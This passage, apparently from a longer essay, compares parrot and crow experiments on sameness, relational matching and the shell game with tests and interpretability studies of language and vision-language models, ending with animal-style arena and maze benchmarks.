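Alex did better with unfamiliar objects than with familiar ones, the opposite of what one would expect if he had memorised the answers. Some of the unfamiliar objects, such as pink woollen pompoms, had colours or materials he could not name, so he could not have been comparing labels for those. Pepperberg attributes the higher score to Alex receiving the objects as rewards and finding new ones more interesting to chew.

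The pairs with two correct answers tested whether Alex was listening to the question. In the ordinary trials, the objects either shared exactly one of the three attributes or differed in exactly one. The right answer was therefore always the odd one out among the three attributes, and a bird could have found it without listening to the question. In the new trials, experimenters might show Alex a yellow wooden triangle and a blue one and ask "What's same?" A bird that ignored the question would say "color", and would almost always be wrong on trials like this. Alex answered nearly all of them correctly.

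In a follow-up, Pepperberg also asked Alex what was different about two identical objects and what was the same about two objects with nothing in common. The correct answer to both questions was "none". His accuracy was between 72 and 84 per cent, depending on how familiar the objects were and whether the score included repeat attempts.

Alex would have had to make the comparison that Premack asked for even if, as a sceptic could say, he had learned six rules such as "if the question is 'same' and the shapes match, say 'shape'". To follow that rule with two objects he had never handled, he would have had to see that their shapes matched and their colours did not.

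### Sameness or low variety

Animals can pass easier tests of "same" and "different" without comparing items one by one. If the experimenter contrasts a display of identical items with a display of different ones, the second is more varied overall. Entropy measures this variety:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the items that are of type i. Sixteen identical icons have an entropy of 0 bits and sixteen different icons have 4 bits, but two different icons have only 1 bit.

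The psychologists Michael Young and Edward Wasserman found that pigeons trained on displays of 16 icons often treated small sets of different icons as "same". This suggests that the birds were responding to a display's overall variety, which falls as the set shrinks, rather than comparing items, since comparing two icons should be at least as easy as comparing 16. Alex could have used variety to judge whether a pair was mostly alike or mostly different, but not to work out that the answer was "shape".

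Variety does not explain how pigeons succeed at matching-to-sample. In this task, a pigeon sees a sample on the middle of three keys and has to peck the side key that matches it, so the keys as a group are equally varied whichever side is correct. *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, a 2021 article on pigeon cognition, describes birds that learned to match shapes and then showed signs of applying the rule to colours. It adds that pigeons are wary of anything new, which can lower their accuracy at first even if they know the rule. Pepperberg dealt with this problem by leaving new objects on a shelf in Alex's view for several days before a test.

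The training items also matter. Song (2024), in *Stimulus-dependent emergence of understanding the same–different concept in budgerigars*, reported that budgerigars could apply "same" and "different" to new dimensions after training on a small set of items that varied in only one dimension. In a second experiment, the birds trained with pairs of discs that were the same or different in colour. Most transferred what they had learned to new colours, but only a few transferred it to another kind of difference. A failure to transfer may therefore reflect the choice of training items rather than a limit of the species.

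### Crows, parrots and pairs of shapes

When Pepperberg published the 1987 results, she did not know whether Alex could learn to judge a relation between relations. *Relational match-to-sample* tests this ability. The subject sees a sample of at least two items and has to choose the option whose items are related in the same way.

Suppose the sample card shows two circles of the same size. One option shows two squares of the same size, and the other shows two circles of different sizes. The squares are correct because they match the sample's relation, "same size", even though the circles look more like the sample. If the sample had been a large circle and a small one, the circles of different sizes would have been correct.

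Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues gave this task to two hooded crows (*Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, 2015). The birds were trained only on identical matches, as Wasserman describes in *Crows Understand Analogies*. They were shown a tray of three cups, and a card on the middle cup showed a colour, a shape or a number of items. Of the two side cups, only the one with the matching card contained food. In the later relational trials, neither side card was identical to the middle card. The crows still chose correctly more than three-quarters of the time, according to an IFLScience news report also titled *Crows Understand Analogies*, whereas guessing would be right half the time. Smirnova and colleagues wrote that only apes had previously managed this after training on identical matches alone.

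Obozova, Smirnova and colleagues reported in *Analogical reasoning in amazons* that Amazon parrots also matched by relation, and did so without any earlier training on relational tasks.

If these results hold, they count against the idea that an animal needs symbols to match by relation. Premack had found that apes with symbol training did better at analogies than apes without it, but the crows had no such training. Pepperberg notes that other researchers have criticised the claims made for animals without symbols. Some critics argue that human analogy depends on complex language, and that we can learn little about it from success with cards.

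A more specific problem is the variety cue. A bird could pass by matching uniform cards to uniform cards and mixed cards to mixed ones, since two identical items have an entropy of 0 bits and two different items have 1 bit. Cards with two identical shapes also tend to be more symmetrical, so the bird could match by symmetry instead. Either strategy is fairly abstract, since it works across colours and shapes, but "analogical reasoning" is a strong term for it. A test with three items per card would be better, because small-large-small and small-small-large have the same variety and differ only in arrangement.

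### Vision-language models on the same task

Early language models did badly with such arrangements in text. Infants who hear strings such as "ga ti ga" soon notice when new syllables break the pattern. In *Is the Computation of Abstract Sameness Relations Human-Like in Neural Language Models?*, Thoma and Roth (2022) gave BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet strings of three word pieces that all followed one pattern, such as "river hue river". They then measured the probability each model assigned to patterns made from new pieces. All three models favoured the pattern in which the last two pieces are the same, regardless of the pattern they had just been given.

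In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models with pictures of three objects in a row. They gave the models two sample pictures as examples of an "XXX" and asked which of two further pictures was also an XXX. For instance, both samples might follow the pattern small-large-small, one with circles and the other with triangles. The relational match would show small-large-small squares in a new colour. The object match would reuse a circle and some triangles from the samples but break the pattern.

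Colour and size could each follow one of five patterns, such as all alike or only the outer two alike. This gave 25 relations, and filling them in with different colours and sizes produced 729 trials. Each model answered every trial twice, once with the options in each order, giving 1,458 answers per model.

Neither answer is wrong, because "XXX" could mean a picture with that arrangement or a picture of those objects. The percentages below therefore measure how often a model preferred the relation, which Minegishi and colleagues call a bias rather than an accuracy. The crows had already learned from food rewards to match cards, whereas the models received no feedback. The last column comes from a separate test, described below.

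| Model | Relational choices, direct answer | With chain of thought | Relational choices when the relation is number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 99.8% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2% | 83.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% | 99.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 99.7% | 100% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 89.3% | 85.3% | 93.8% |
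| InternVL3 8B | 28.9% | 51.7% | 25.8% |
| InternVL3 38B | 100% | 98.8% | 98.4% |

GPT-5.4-mini usually chose the familiar objects when told to answer without reasoning, but usually chose the relation when invited to think step by step. Its 32 per cent therefore does not show that it was unable to identify the relation. Writing a description of each picture may have made the shared pattern more obvious, or it may have changed how the model interpreted the question.

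A score near 50 per cent is also ambiguous because a model that always answers "Image A" will score exactly 50, since each trial appears in both orders. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored 50.0 per cent, which could reflect such a habit rather than a balanced preference.

In the harder test, the two samples shared only the number of objects, for example three red squares and three blue triangles. The relational match might show three green circles, and the object match five red squares. The case for the relational answer is stronger here, because the red squares resemble only one of the samples. GPT-5.4 chose the relational match 82.5 per cent of the time. In the remaining trials it may have miscounted, or counted correctly and still chosen the familiar squares. Asking it to count the objects in a separate task would help show which happened.

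The main test also had a version of the variety problem, because the sample and the relational match each contained a single shape, while the object match mixed shapes. A model could have chosen the more uniform picture without considering the pattern of colours and sizes. Minegishi and colleagues rebuilt the object match with a single shape and retested six models, and no model's score changed by more than two percentage points. The new version removed the shape cue, but one option could still have more varied colours or sizes than the other. A more direct test would be to score only the trials in which the options differ purely in arrangement, which would also allow a useful comparison with crows.

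Models generally chose the relation more often when each picture contained more objects. On a separate set of trials, GPT-5.4-mini chose it about 23 per cent of the time with three objects and 67 per cent with 20. Small random differences between objects lowered the rate, from about 100 to 92 per cent for Gemma 4 26B at the strongest setting. Minegishi and colleagues compare the overall pattern to the way children shift from matching objects to matching relations as they develop. The comparison is loose, because a large model is a separate system rather than a later stage of a small one, and no children or adults took this version of the test.

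The strongest models' unanimous choices matter most for the stochastic parrot claim. A system that relied on surface resemblance would have chosen the object match, which was built from pieces of the samples. These models instead chose the relational match, which used new shapes, on hundreds of newly generated pictures. But contamination could have influenced their choices. Psychologists have written a great deal about relational matching and usually treat the relational choice as the more mature one, so a model could have learned from those texts which kind of answer is expected. It would still have to find the relation in each new picture, so contamination would explain the models' preference for relational matches better than their ability to find them.

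### Objects first, relations later

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond the Doors of Perception* that very different processes can lead to the same choices. They looked inside image networks they had trained on same/different judgements and relational matching. The best of these networks were correct on at least 97 per cent of new images.

In a network based on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned pictures, the early layers mostly gathered information within each object. Later attention heads connected the two objects in a pair, and then one pair with the other, which is the order a person might follow. On the simpler task of judging two objects, the researchers could change the network's answer from "different" to "same" by giving both objects the same colour code inside the network. This also worked well with invented colours, made by adding the codes for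 real ones, so the network's comparison was more general than a list of known colours. It did not work well with random codes.

Minegishi and colleagues found a similar sequence in models that nobody had trained on their task. At each layer, they took the list of numbers that represented each of the four pictures and measured how similar the lists were:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. They then checked whether the two samples were closer to the object match or to the relational match. In Qwen3.5 9B, objects dominated the early layers, and the relation took over about 30 per cent of the way through. In the 4B version this happened at about 45 per cent. In the 0.8B version, objects dominated throughout.

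Minegishi and colleagues describe this as two competing circuits, but the similarity scores alone are not enough to establish competition. One score compares the network's similarities with an ideal pattern for objects and the other with an ideal pattern for relations, and these two patterns have a correlation of −0.5. When one score goes up, the other will therefore tend to go down, even if a single process is gradually changing what it represents.

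The researchers also intervened on the model directly, which gives stronger evidence. They ran Gemma 4 26B on a trial twice, first with the relational match as Image A and then with it as Image B, and copied the output of one attention head at a time from the second run into the first. Most heads made almost no difference. One head near the end of the network supported the relational answer, and replacing its output cut the odds of that answer to just over a third of their previous value. Another head, in the middle of the network, supported the object match.

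They then switched off the heads that most strongly supported the relation and gave the model 30 trials in both orders.

| Heads switched off | Relational choices, direct answer | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| The strongest one | 86.7% | 100% |
| The three strongest | 50% | 100% |

Switching off these heads lowered the model's score to chance, so the model needed them to choose the relation when it answered directly. But if an object circuit had then taken over, the model should have chosen the object match and scored well below 50 per cent. The heads may not do what their name suggests. The two runs differed only in which letter was correct, so the copying method would also pick out a head that simply passes on "A" or "B" after earlier layers have computed the answer. The strongest head is very close to the output, which fits this explanation.

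Another test suggests that the heads matter beyond these pictures. In two Gemma models, switching off the three strongest heads reduced accuracy on coloured-grid puzzles more than switching off three random heads did. But random heads are a weak comparison, because most heads have little effect on anything. A fairer test would switch off three equally influential heads with no link to relations.

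The chain-of-thought column is the clearest example of a difference that behaviour does not reveal. With all its heads intact, Gemma 4 26B chose the relation every time, whether or not it wrote out its reasoning. Only the intervention showed that the two perfect scores depended on different routes through the network. Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment on GPT-5.4, because OpenAI has not published its parameters. Minegishi and colleagues accept that either real abstraction or a simpler strategy could produce a perfect score on their main test.

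### Looking inside a bird

*Recent developments in parrot cognition* (Rössler and Auersperg, 2022) reviews research on the structure of parrot brains. It describes the high density of neurons in parrots and crows, and a region of the bird forebrain that works much like the prefrontal cortex, which mammals use for planning and self-control. These findings make complex reasoning in birds more plausible, but they cannot show how Alex compared two pompoms.

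In 2013, the neuroscientists Lena Veit and Andreas Nieder reported recordings from single neurons in that region, made while crows followed a cue to choose either the same picture as before or a different one. Some neurons responded according to the rule, whichever pictures the crow was looking at. Like a probe in a language model, such a recording shows that the brain carries the information, but not that the bird's choice depends on it.

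Briefly silencing those neurons while a crow matched cards by relation would be equivalent to switching off attention heads. If the crow then began to choose cards with familiar shapes, that would be good evidence of two competing processes, and better evidence than Gemma's performance falling to chance.

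## The shell game: tracking hidden objects as they move

When Alex compared two objects, he could see both. In the shell game, an experimenter covers the objects and moves them around, so the subject has to remember something it cannot see and update that memory after every move. This makes the game a direct test of *no model*. It is also the closest match between a parrot experiment and a language-model experiment, because researchers have given parrots and language models versions of the game with the same basic rules.

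### Griffin, students and children

Hrag Pailian, then a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, ran the parrot version with Pepperberg, Carey and the psychologist Justin Halberda. *Age and Species Comparisons of Visual Mental Manipulation Ability* describes how they tested Griffin, who was 22, along with 21 Harvard undergraduates and 21 children aged six to eight.

The experimenter showed the subject two, three or four woollen pompoms of different colours for about two seconds, then covered each with a black cup. The experimenter then swapped two cups at a time, up to four times, with each swap taking two seconds. Finally, the experimenter held up another pompom, and the subject had to touch the cup hiding the pompom of the same colour. Any of the hidden colours could come up, so the subject had to keep track of them all.

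Griffin and each adult completed 120 trials, eight for every combination of pompoms and swaps. Each child completed 36 trials, three per combination, with at most three swaps. Most of the figures below are approximate and come from Pepperberg's own account.

| Pompoms | Swaps | Griffin | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 4 | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
| 3 | 0 | 100% | over 96% | a little below adults |
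| 3 | 1 | 100% | a few points lower | 80% |
| 3 | 2 | 7 of 8 | a few points lower again | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 100% | a few points lower again | 70% |
| 3 | 4 | 100% | 80% | – |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | over 96% | below adults |
| 4 | 1 | 100% | below Griffin | 70% |
| 4 | 2 | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 62.5% | over 70% | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | just over 70% | – |

Griffin did at least as well as the adults until he had to follow four pompoms through three or four swaps. He was probably not just remembering where each pompom started. A single random swap among four cups leaves a given pompom in place half the time, so a bird that ignored the swap would score about 50 per cent, and Griffin got all eight trials right. His score of 4 out of 8 in the hardest condition is much weaker evidence, because a bird guessing among four cups would do at least that well 11 per cent of the time.

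The trials became harder in a fixed order, so the parrot's decline might have been due to boredom. Towards the end he sometimes refused to take part when he saw four cups. Eleven months later, the researchers gave him 60 new trials with four pompoms and four swaps, and varied how often the target itself moved. He was right on all 12 trials when it stayed put, 9 of 12 when it moved once, 9 when it moved twice, 4 when it moved three times and 7 when it moved four times. Boredom or fading memory should have lowered all five scores about equally. The researchers therefore thought the hard part was updating his memory as the target moved, though 12 trials per condition is too few to trace the decline precisely.

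To avoid cueing Griffin, the experimenter also touched every cup before the test, so that the last one touched was not a clue, and watched his beak instead of the cups. But the same person had moved the cups and could have known the answer. Using an experimenter who had not seen the swaps would have been safer.

The conditions favoured the parrot, Griffin, although Harvard Gazette's *When a bird brain tops Harvard students on a test* (2020) presented the result as a win for him. The students had to repeat two digits aloud throughout each trial to stop them from rehearsing the colours in words. Griffin knows colour labels, and nothing prevented him from rehearsing them silently. He also did two or three trials a day over about 50 days, while the students did all of theirs in one session of about two hours.

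The researchers concluded that manipulating visual memories is not uniquely human. They also called the ability evolutionarily ancient, but one parrot is not enough evidence for that. Birds and mammals could have inherited it from a common ancestor more than 300 million years ago or evolved it separately, and the researchers acknowledged that their data could not show which. Tests of reptiles and many more birds and mammals would help.

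### Videos without shortcuts

The Perception Test, a video benchmark, includes shell games filmed with real cups. Google's Gemini 3 Pro (2025) scored 80 per cent on them. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) found that in many of the clips a model could identify the right cup from a single frame, because the cups were transparent or looked different from one another. On the 65 clips that had three identical, opaque cups and at least one swap, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 per cent, no better than guessing.

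Liu and Lee then generated 100 videos of their own, called VET-Bench. Half show a ball under one of three identical cups, and half show a playing card that turns face down among two others. Five two-second swaps follow. Once the ball or card is out of sight, no single frame shows where it is or which two objects are changing places, so a viewer has to follow the movement from frame to frame.

They tested models that accept video, including Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.5, Doubao Seed 2.0, GLM-4.6V-Flash and Molmo2. All of them scored close to 33 per cent, the chance level. Their errors fell into three groups:

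- Some models, including Molmo2, simply named a position without any reasoning, and their answers looked like guesses.
- Others described the shuffling too vaguely to use. Kimi K2.5 wrote that the cups moved around and "return to their original positions".
- The Gemini 3 models listed the swaps one by one and reasoned correctly from the list, but the list was wrong. It included swaps of the wrong cups and swaps that never happened.

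Most models were nearly perfect when there were no swaps, and did much worse after just one. They may still have seen some of the swaps. With three cups, a random swap is equally likely to leave the ball in any position, so a viewer who misses one swap can only guess where the ball is. A model that followed half the swaps would score only about 35 per cent on five-swap games.

*MET-Bench* (Cohen and Mooney, 2025) tested whether seeing the swaps was the problem by showing each one in a separate picture, which made it easy to see, and compared this with a text version in which the model read "1 swap 2" and so on. Each game had ten swaps. On the text version, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) scored 33 per cent when it answered immediately and 98.2 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning. With pictures it scored only 36.6 per cent even with reasoning, although it could identify the swap in a single picture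 every time. When it had to turn all the pictures into text before reasoning, it scored 98.2 per cent again.

GPT-4o could therefore detect the swaps and track the ball, but it combined these abilities only when someone divided the task for it. Newer models combined them without help. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored 99 per cent on the picture version and Claude Opus 4.5 100 per cent.

A training experiment better supports the stochastic parrot claim. Cohen and Mooney used reinforcement learning to teach the game to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Training on text raised its score on text from 38 to 92 per cent but left it at chance on pictures. Training on pictures raised its score on pictures to 90 per cent but hardly improved its score on text. A system that had grasped what a swap does should have been able to apply that knowledge in both formats, especially if it could already recognise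 the swaps.

### Three cups, three swaps

The cups are at positions 1, 2 and 3, and (1 2) means a swap of the cups at positions 1 and 2. In this example, the ball starts at position 1.

| Swap | Ball moves from | Ball moves to |
|---|---|---|
| (1 2) | 1 | 2 |
| (2 3) | 2 | 3 |
| (1 3) | 3 | 1 |

Each swap is a permutation, a rule that assigns every position a new one. If pₜ is the ball's position after swap number t, and sₜ is the rule for that swap, then

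pₜ = sₜ(pₜ₋₁), and so p₃ = s₃(s₂(s₁(p₀))).

The order of the swaps matters. If (2 3) comes before (1 2), the ball ends at position 2 instead of 1, so counting how often each pair changes places is not enough. Griffin had to apply the rules to every pompom because he did not know which one he would need to find.

A transformer that answers immediately has a fixed number of layers in which to track the swaps. Each layer uses the output of the layers below it, so one layer can work out the position after the first swap, the next can handle the second swap, and so on until there are no layers left. A network can save layers by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. Fifty swaps would then take about six rounds instead of 50. But longer games still need more rounds, and the number of layers is fixed.

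Liu and Lee proved a formal version of this limit. They showed that tracking five or more identical objects is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹. Earlier work had shown that a transformer of fixed depth that answers immediately can only solve problems in another class, TC⁰. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as most computer scientists believe, no such transformer can answer correctly for games of every length.

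The proof does not explain the failures on VET-Bench, which has only three objects and five swaps. Liu and Lee also tried to train a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to answer questions about such videos directly, but it was still at chance after 60 passes through 500 videos. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, later trained a related model, Qwen3.5-4B, to answer correctly on every VET-Bench video with a single word. During training they gave it the ball's position throughout each video, not just at the end. So with the right training, a model that answers immediately can learn to solve short games. However, Qwen3.5-4B is not a standard transformer. Only 8 of its 32 layers are attention layers, and the other 24 carry a running summary forward as they read. According to Ye and colleagues, layers of that kind cannot keep track of arbitrarily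 many permutations either.

A model can avoid the limit on depth by writing out its steps. After it writes "the ball is at 2", those words become new input, and the model can use all its layers again for the next swap. The number of updates can then grow with the length of the text.

Liu and Lee used this to improve Molmo2, which its developers had trained to write down an object's coordinates every half second. When asked where a card ended up, Molmo2 guessed instead of using this skill. The researchers trained it on 300 text-only examples to write the coordinates first and then take its answer from the last ones. Its score rose from about chance to 91 per cent. Since the new training included no videos, Molmo2 must already have been able to follow the card.

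### A model that carries its result forward

By November 2026, models that reasoned before answering could solve the short games. The table shows Ye and colleagues' results as percentages. The picture games show each swap as one image.

| Model | Cup video, 5 swaps | Pictures, 10 swaps | Cup video, 16 swaps | Pictures, 50 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, immediate answer | 30 | 34 | 32 | 35 |
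| GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning | 84 | 99 | 78 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 96 | 97.6 | 34 | 40 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the game | 100 | 91.6 | 37 | 38 |
| RecurrentVLM | 100 | 99.6 | 91 | 99 |

Claude Opus 5.5 failed on long games, as Ye and colleagues wrote that reasoning models do, but GPT-6 Sol did well on them. Claude's drop is also too steep to be explained by occasional slips. At the steady error rate implied by its 96 per cent on five swaps, it would still get about 88 per cent on 16. Something else must go wrong in longer games, perhaps in how it reads a long series of images.

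RecurrentVLM is a modified version of Qwen3.5-4B. An attention layer processes each new frame using information it stored about earlier frames. Normally, a layer stores information based on its input, so only higher layers can use its result for one frame when the next frame arrives. Ye and colleagues made each attention layer store information based on its output instead. The same layer can now look up the ball's last position, apply the current swap and store the new position, as many times as the game requires.

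They trained the model on picture games with at most 30 swaps. It then got 99 per cent right on games with 50 swaps and 84 per cent on games with 100. The unmodified model, trained on the same data, scored close to chance at 30 swaps. In another experiment, with up to three balls under three or five cups, the modified model scored between 87 and 100 per cent on 50 swaps, and the unmodified one scored between 20 and 44 per cent.

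In the unmodified model, linear probes could first read the ball's position about one attention layer deeper for every two swaps, and after about ten swaps they could not read it in any layer. In the modified model, they could read it after the fourth attention layer throughout games of 100 swaps. The researchers also copied the stored information from one game into another halfway through. From then on, 98 per cent of the model's answers matched the game the information came from. The model was therefore using a record of where the ball was, which contradicts *no model* for this system.

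The modified model stayed at chance when Ye and colleagues trained it without giving it the ball's position along the way. On general video questions, it was better than the unmodified model at judging the state of things after an action. But it was worse at recalling the order of events, with 70 per cent correct against 78 per cent, apparently because each update overwrites some of what came before.

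### Boxes and stories

Researchers have tested the same ability in plain text for longer. In the boxes task, a model reads what seven boxes contain, then a list of changes such as "Move the map from Box 6 to Box 2", and must state the final contents. Early models often repeated the starting description. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) found that Meta's Llama 7B (2023) correctly stated the contents of 98 per cent of the boxes that had not changed, but only 4 per cent of those that had. GPT-3 had also failed, while GPT-3.5 had some success. Further training on computer code helped several models, possibly because variables in a program also change value as it runs.

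Everyday stories are easier. For *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote short stories in which someone tidies a room and moves up to four objects between containers. People had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to say where an object was. Their accuracy fell from 87 per cent on the simplest stories to 65 per cent on the hardest they received. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both from 2024, were close to perfect at every level. Replacing the objects' names with made-up words such as "wawed" changed the models' accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so they were not relying on which objects usually go in which containers.

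Drożdż and Heilbron also reported human-level tracking in Pythia 410M, a very small model from 2023. They measured whether the model gave a higher probability to a correct continuation of the story than to an incorrect one. This result is less convincing because, in several of their examples, the incorrect continuation has the character take the object out of a container that the story has not mentioned. A model could give that continuation a lower probability just by favouring words that have already appeared.

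Most of these stories also require less updating than the shell game. "She moved the coin to the basket" gives the coin's current location, whatever happened before, while "Swap cups 1 and 2" is useful only to someone who already knows where the ball is.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked inside CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B during the boxes task. They found no sign that either model kept an up-to-date record of all the boxes while reading. Instead, the models gathered the information relevant to the box being asked about all at once, at the end of the question.

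To handle removals, the models marked the removed object in a way that made it less likely to appear in the answer for any box. This works as long as each object occurs only once. It should fail if the hat is in Box 3 and the story then includes a pointless instruction to remove the hat from Box 0. In such tests, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left the object out of the answer for Box 3 in 84 per cent of cases, and the larger Llama did so in 49 per cent. When the researchers erased the mark inside the network, the object returned to the answer in 66 and 59 per cent of those failures, respectively.

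This is closer to the stochastic parrot claim than RecurrentVLM's running record is. The models used a shortcut that worked for the usual wording but failed when the wording was unusual. But the shortcut involves more than copying, since it marks objects and combines facts from different sentences. The larger model also did much better on one of the altered tests, in which the story removed an object and later put it in another box. CodeLlama-13B left the object out 62 per cent of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B only 1 per cent.

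### Why models lose the ball

The models failed for different reasons. Gemini 3 Pro reasoned correctly about swaps that it had misperceived, so its main problem on VET-Bench was perception. GPT-4o perceived the pictures correctly but did not turn them into steps it could reason about. The unmodified Qwen3.5-4B learned the short games but lost the ball in long ones because its architecture gave it no way to carry its last result forward within the same attention layer. None of these models seems to have misunderstood the rules.

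The failure is still relevant to the claim, even if it is "architectural". The *no model* view predicts that answers after 50 swaps will be no better than guesses, as the immediate answers are. But that prediction fails for GPT-6 Sol when it reasons in writing. There are 3⁵⁰ possible sequences of 50 swaps, about 700 billion trillion, so it cannot have memorised the answers. It may well have learned the method from text, as children learn long multiplication from a teacher, but it still has to apply the method to each new sequence.

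The record is then on the page and not in the model, but the same is true of a person who plays blindfold chess badly and can follow any game with pen and paper. That person lacks working memory, but nobody would say they have no idea where the pieces are. When Bender and colleagues stated *No model*, they did not distinguish between a system that cannot represent a situation and one that can do so only by writing things down.

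### What separates the two experiments

| | Griffin | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What to remember | Up to four colours and their places | Usually the place of one ball |
| Length | Up to 4 swaps | Usually 5 to 50 swaps |
| What the subject sees | Real cups in continuous motion | Video frames, or one picture per swap |
| Preparation | Three demonstrations and earlier tests with hidden objects | Web-scale training; for RecurrentVLM, also about 10,000 practice games |
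| Answer | One tap of the beak | One word, or hundreds of words of reasoning first |
| Amount of evidence | One bird, 8 trials per condition | Dozens to hundreds of games per condition |

These differences rule out an overall ranking. GPT-6 Sol followed one ball through far more swaps than Griffin saw, but it could write down each position. Griffin had to remember the colours as well as the moves, and nobody has tested how he would do with a single pompom and 16 swaps. A random guess would also be right more often with three cups (33 per cent) than with four (25 per cent).

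A narrower comparison includes only models that had to answer immediately, as Griffin did. The models that Liu and Lee tested this way usually lost track of a single ball after one or two swaps. Griffin made one mistake in 32 trials when he followed three pompoms through one to four swaps. On that version of the task, he was clearly better than any general-purpose model tested so far, and only models trained specifically for the game matched him.

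## Mazes and arenas without instructions

In the shell game, the models were asked in writing where the ball had gone, so they did not have to work out what the game was. A rat in a maze gets no instructions and has to learn by exploring that there is food, that the food is at the end of certain corridors, and that a corridor stays empty once the rat has eaten the food there.

This difference matters because a language model may recognise a worded puzzle from its training text. Without the wording, the model is in a position more like the animal's. But language is hard to remove completely, and some tests based on animal research still contain a lot of it.

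### The Animal-AI arena

Animal-AI is a 3D simulation in which AI systems can take the kinds of tests that psychologists give to animals. The player controls a small sphere in a walled arena. Green and yellow balls earn points, red balls deduct points and end the game, and the score drops steadily over time. The tasks span ten levels: level 1 requires little more than moving to a ball, level 8 involves balls hidden behind obstacles, and level 10 requires using an object as a tool.

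Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please*, connected GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to the arena. They used 40 tasks, four from each level, that 59 children aged six to ten had already played. The models received a picture of the view from the sphere and replied with commands such as "Turn(45);" or "Go(10);". Each model tried each task three times.

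The models passed some tasks at levels 1 and 2 and an occasional one at levels 5, 6 and 8, but scored near zero on most of the harder levels. The children did better throughout. In a second experiment on the first three levels, showing the models a worked example of a simple arena made no consistent difference.

The tasks came from research on animals, but the models were given the rules in a prompt and did not have to discover what to do. The prompt specified which balls to collect and warned about red "lava puddles", a ramp they could not climb back over, and lights that might go out. A lack of instructions therefore cannot explain their failures.

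Poor steering could explain many of them. The children could change direction at any moment, while a model could send at most 30 scripts and saw only one picture after each, so if it turned around it could miss a ball at its side. The prompt also told the models never to turn by less than 25 degrees. If a ball is 15 units away and 10 degrees to one side, a sphere that goes straight ahead will pass about 2.6 units from the ball's centre, and the sphere is only one unit wide. A model could correct its aim with a wide turn one way and a slightly narrower turn back, but that would use more scripts.

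Mecattaf and colleagues noticed that models often lined up almost correctly and then narrowly missed the ball. They accepted that on some tasks controlling movement may have been harder than the reasoning. So a model that failed at level 8 may still have remembered where the ball was.

### Rodent tests drawn in text

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) does not tell the model what produces reward. The benchmark recreates nine procedures from research on mice and rats as maps made of text characters. In one, the subject has to learn which lever delivers food. In another, the shuttle box, it has to move to the other side of a chamber when a signal warns of a shock. The prompt, which is the same for all nine, says that the model is in a behavioural experiment and should collect as much reward as possible, and lists four actions: step forward, turn left, turn right and stay put.

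| Subject | Average over nine tasks | Radial arm maze |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 90% |
| Rodents (estimated) | 78.9% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.0% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.6% | 0% |
| Random actions | 38.0% | – |

The radial arm maze has eight arms leading off a central area, and four of them contain food. A trial lasts at most 400 steps. The model can send up to eight actions at a time, and it sees only its last five exchanges with the program. It can also keep notes of up to 500 characters.

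Suppose the food is in arms 1, 4, 6 and 7. One successful trial could go like this:

| Visit | Arm | Food? | Arms the model must now avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | no | 1, 5 |
| 3 | 4 | yes | 1, 4, 5 |
| 4 | 7 | yes | 1, 4, 5, 7 |
| 5 | 2 | no | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 |
| 6 | 6 | yes | trial complete |

The model's first clue about the task, the food in arm 1, is misleading. The prompt's general advice is to repeat whatever brings reward, but arm 1 is now empty. The model has to learn that in this task it should go somewhere new after finding food.

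The model also has to remember which arms it has visited. If each visit takes two exchanges, one to go in and one to come out, the last five exchanges cover only two and a half visits. When the model chooses its fourth arm, its entry into arm 1 is no longer in view, so it has to rely on its notes.

A subject that never repeats an arm needs 7.2 visits on average to find all the food. One that chooses an arm at random each time needs

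8/4 + 8/3 + 8/2 + 8/1 ≈ 16.7 visits,

because its chance of finding more food falls from 4 in 8 to 1 in 8 as it goes along. But 400 steps may be enough for both. If a round trip takes 12 steps, there is time for 33 visits, and the forgetful subject will find all the food about 95 per cent of the time.

A high score is therefore evidence of memory only if repeat visits count as failures. The rodent figure of 70 per cent counts only trials without repeat visits. Bugaud describes the models' task as visiting the baited arms without revisiting any, but lists the lack of an explicit penalty for revisits among the simplifications. The order of each model's visits would be more informative than its success rate, and would also show whether the model had simply gone round the maze clockwise, which requires hardly any memory.

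GPT-4.1's score of zero is not good evidence of poor memory either. It had only three trials with each version of the display. Across the benchmark it mostly stayed put, and a subject that hardly moves will fail this maze even if its memory is good.

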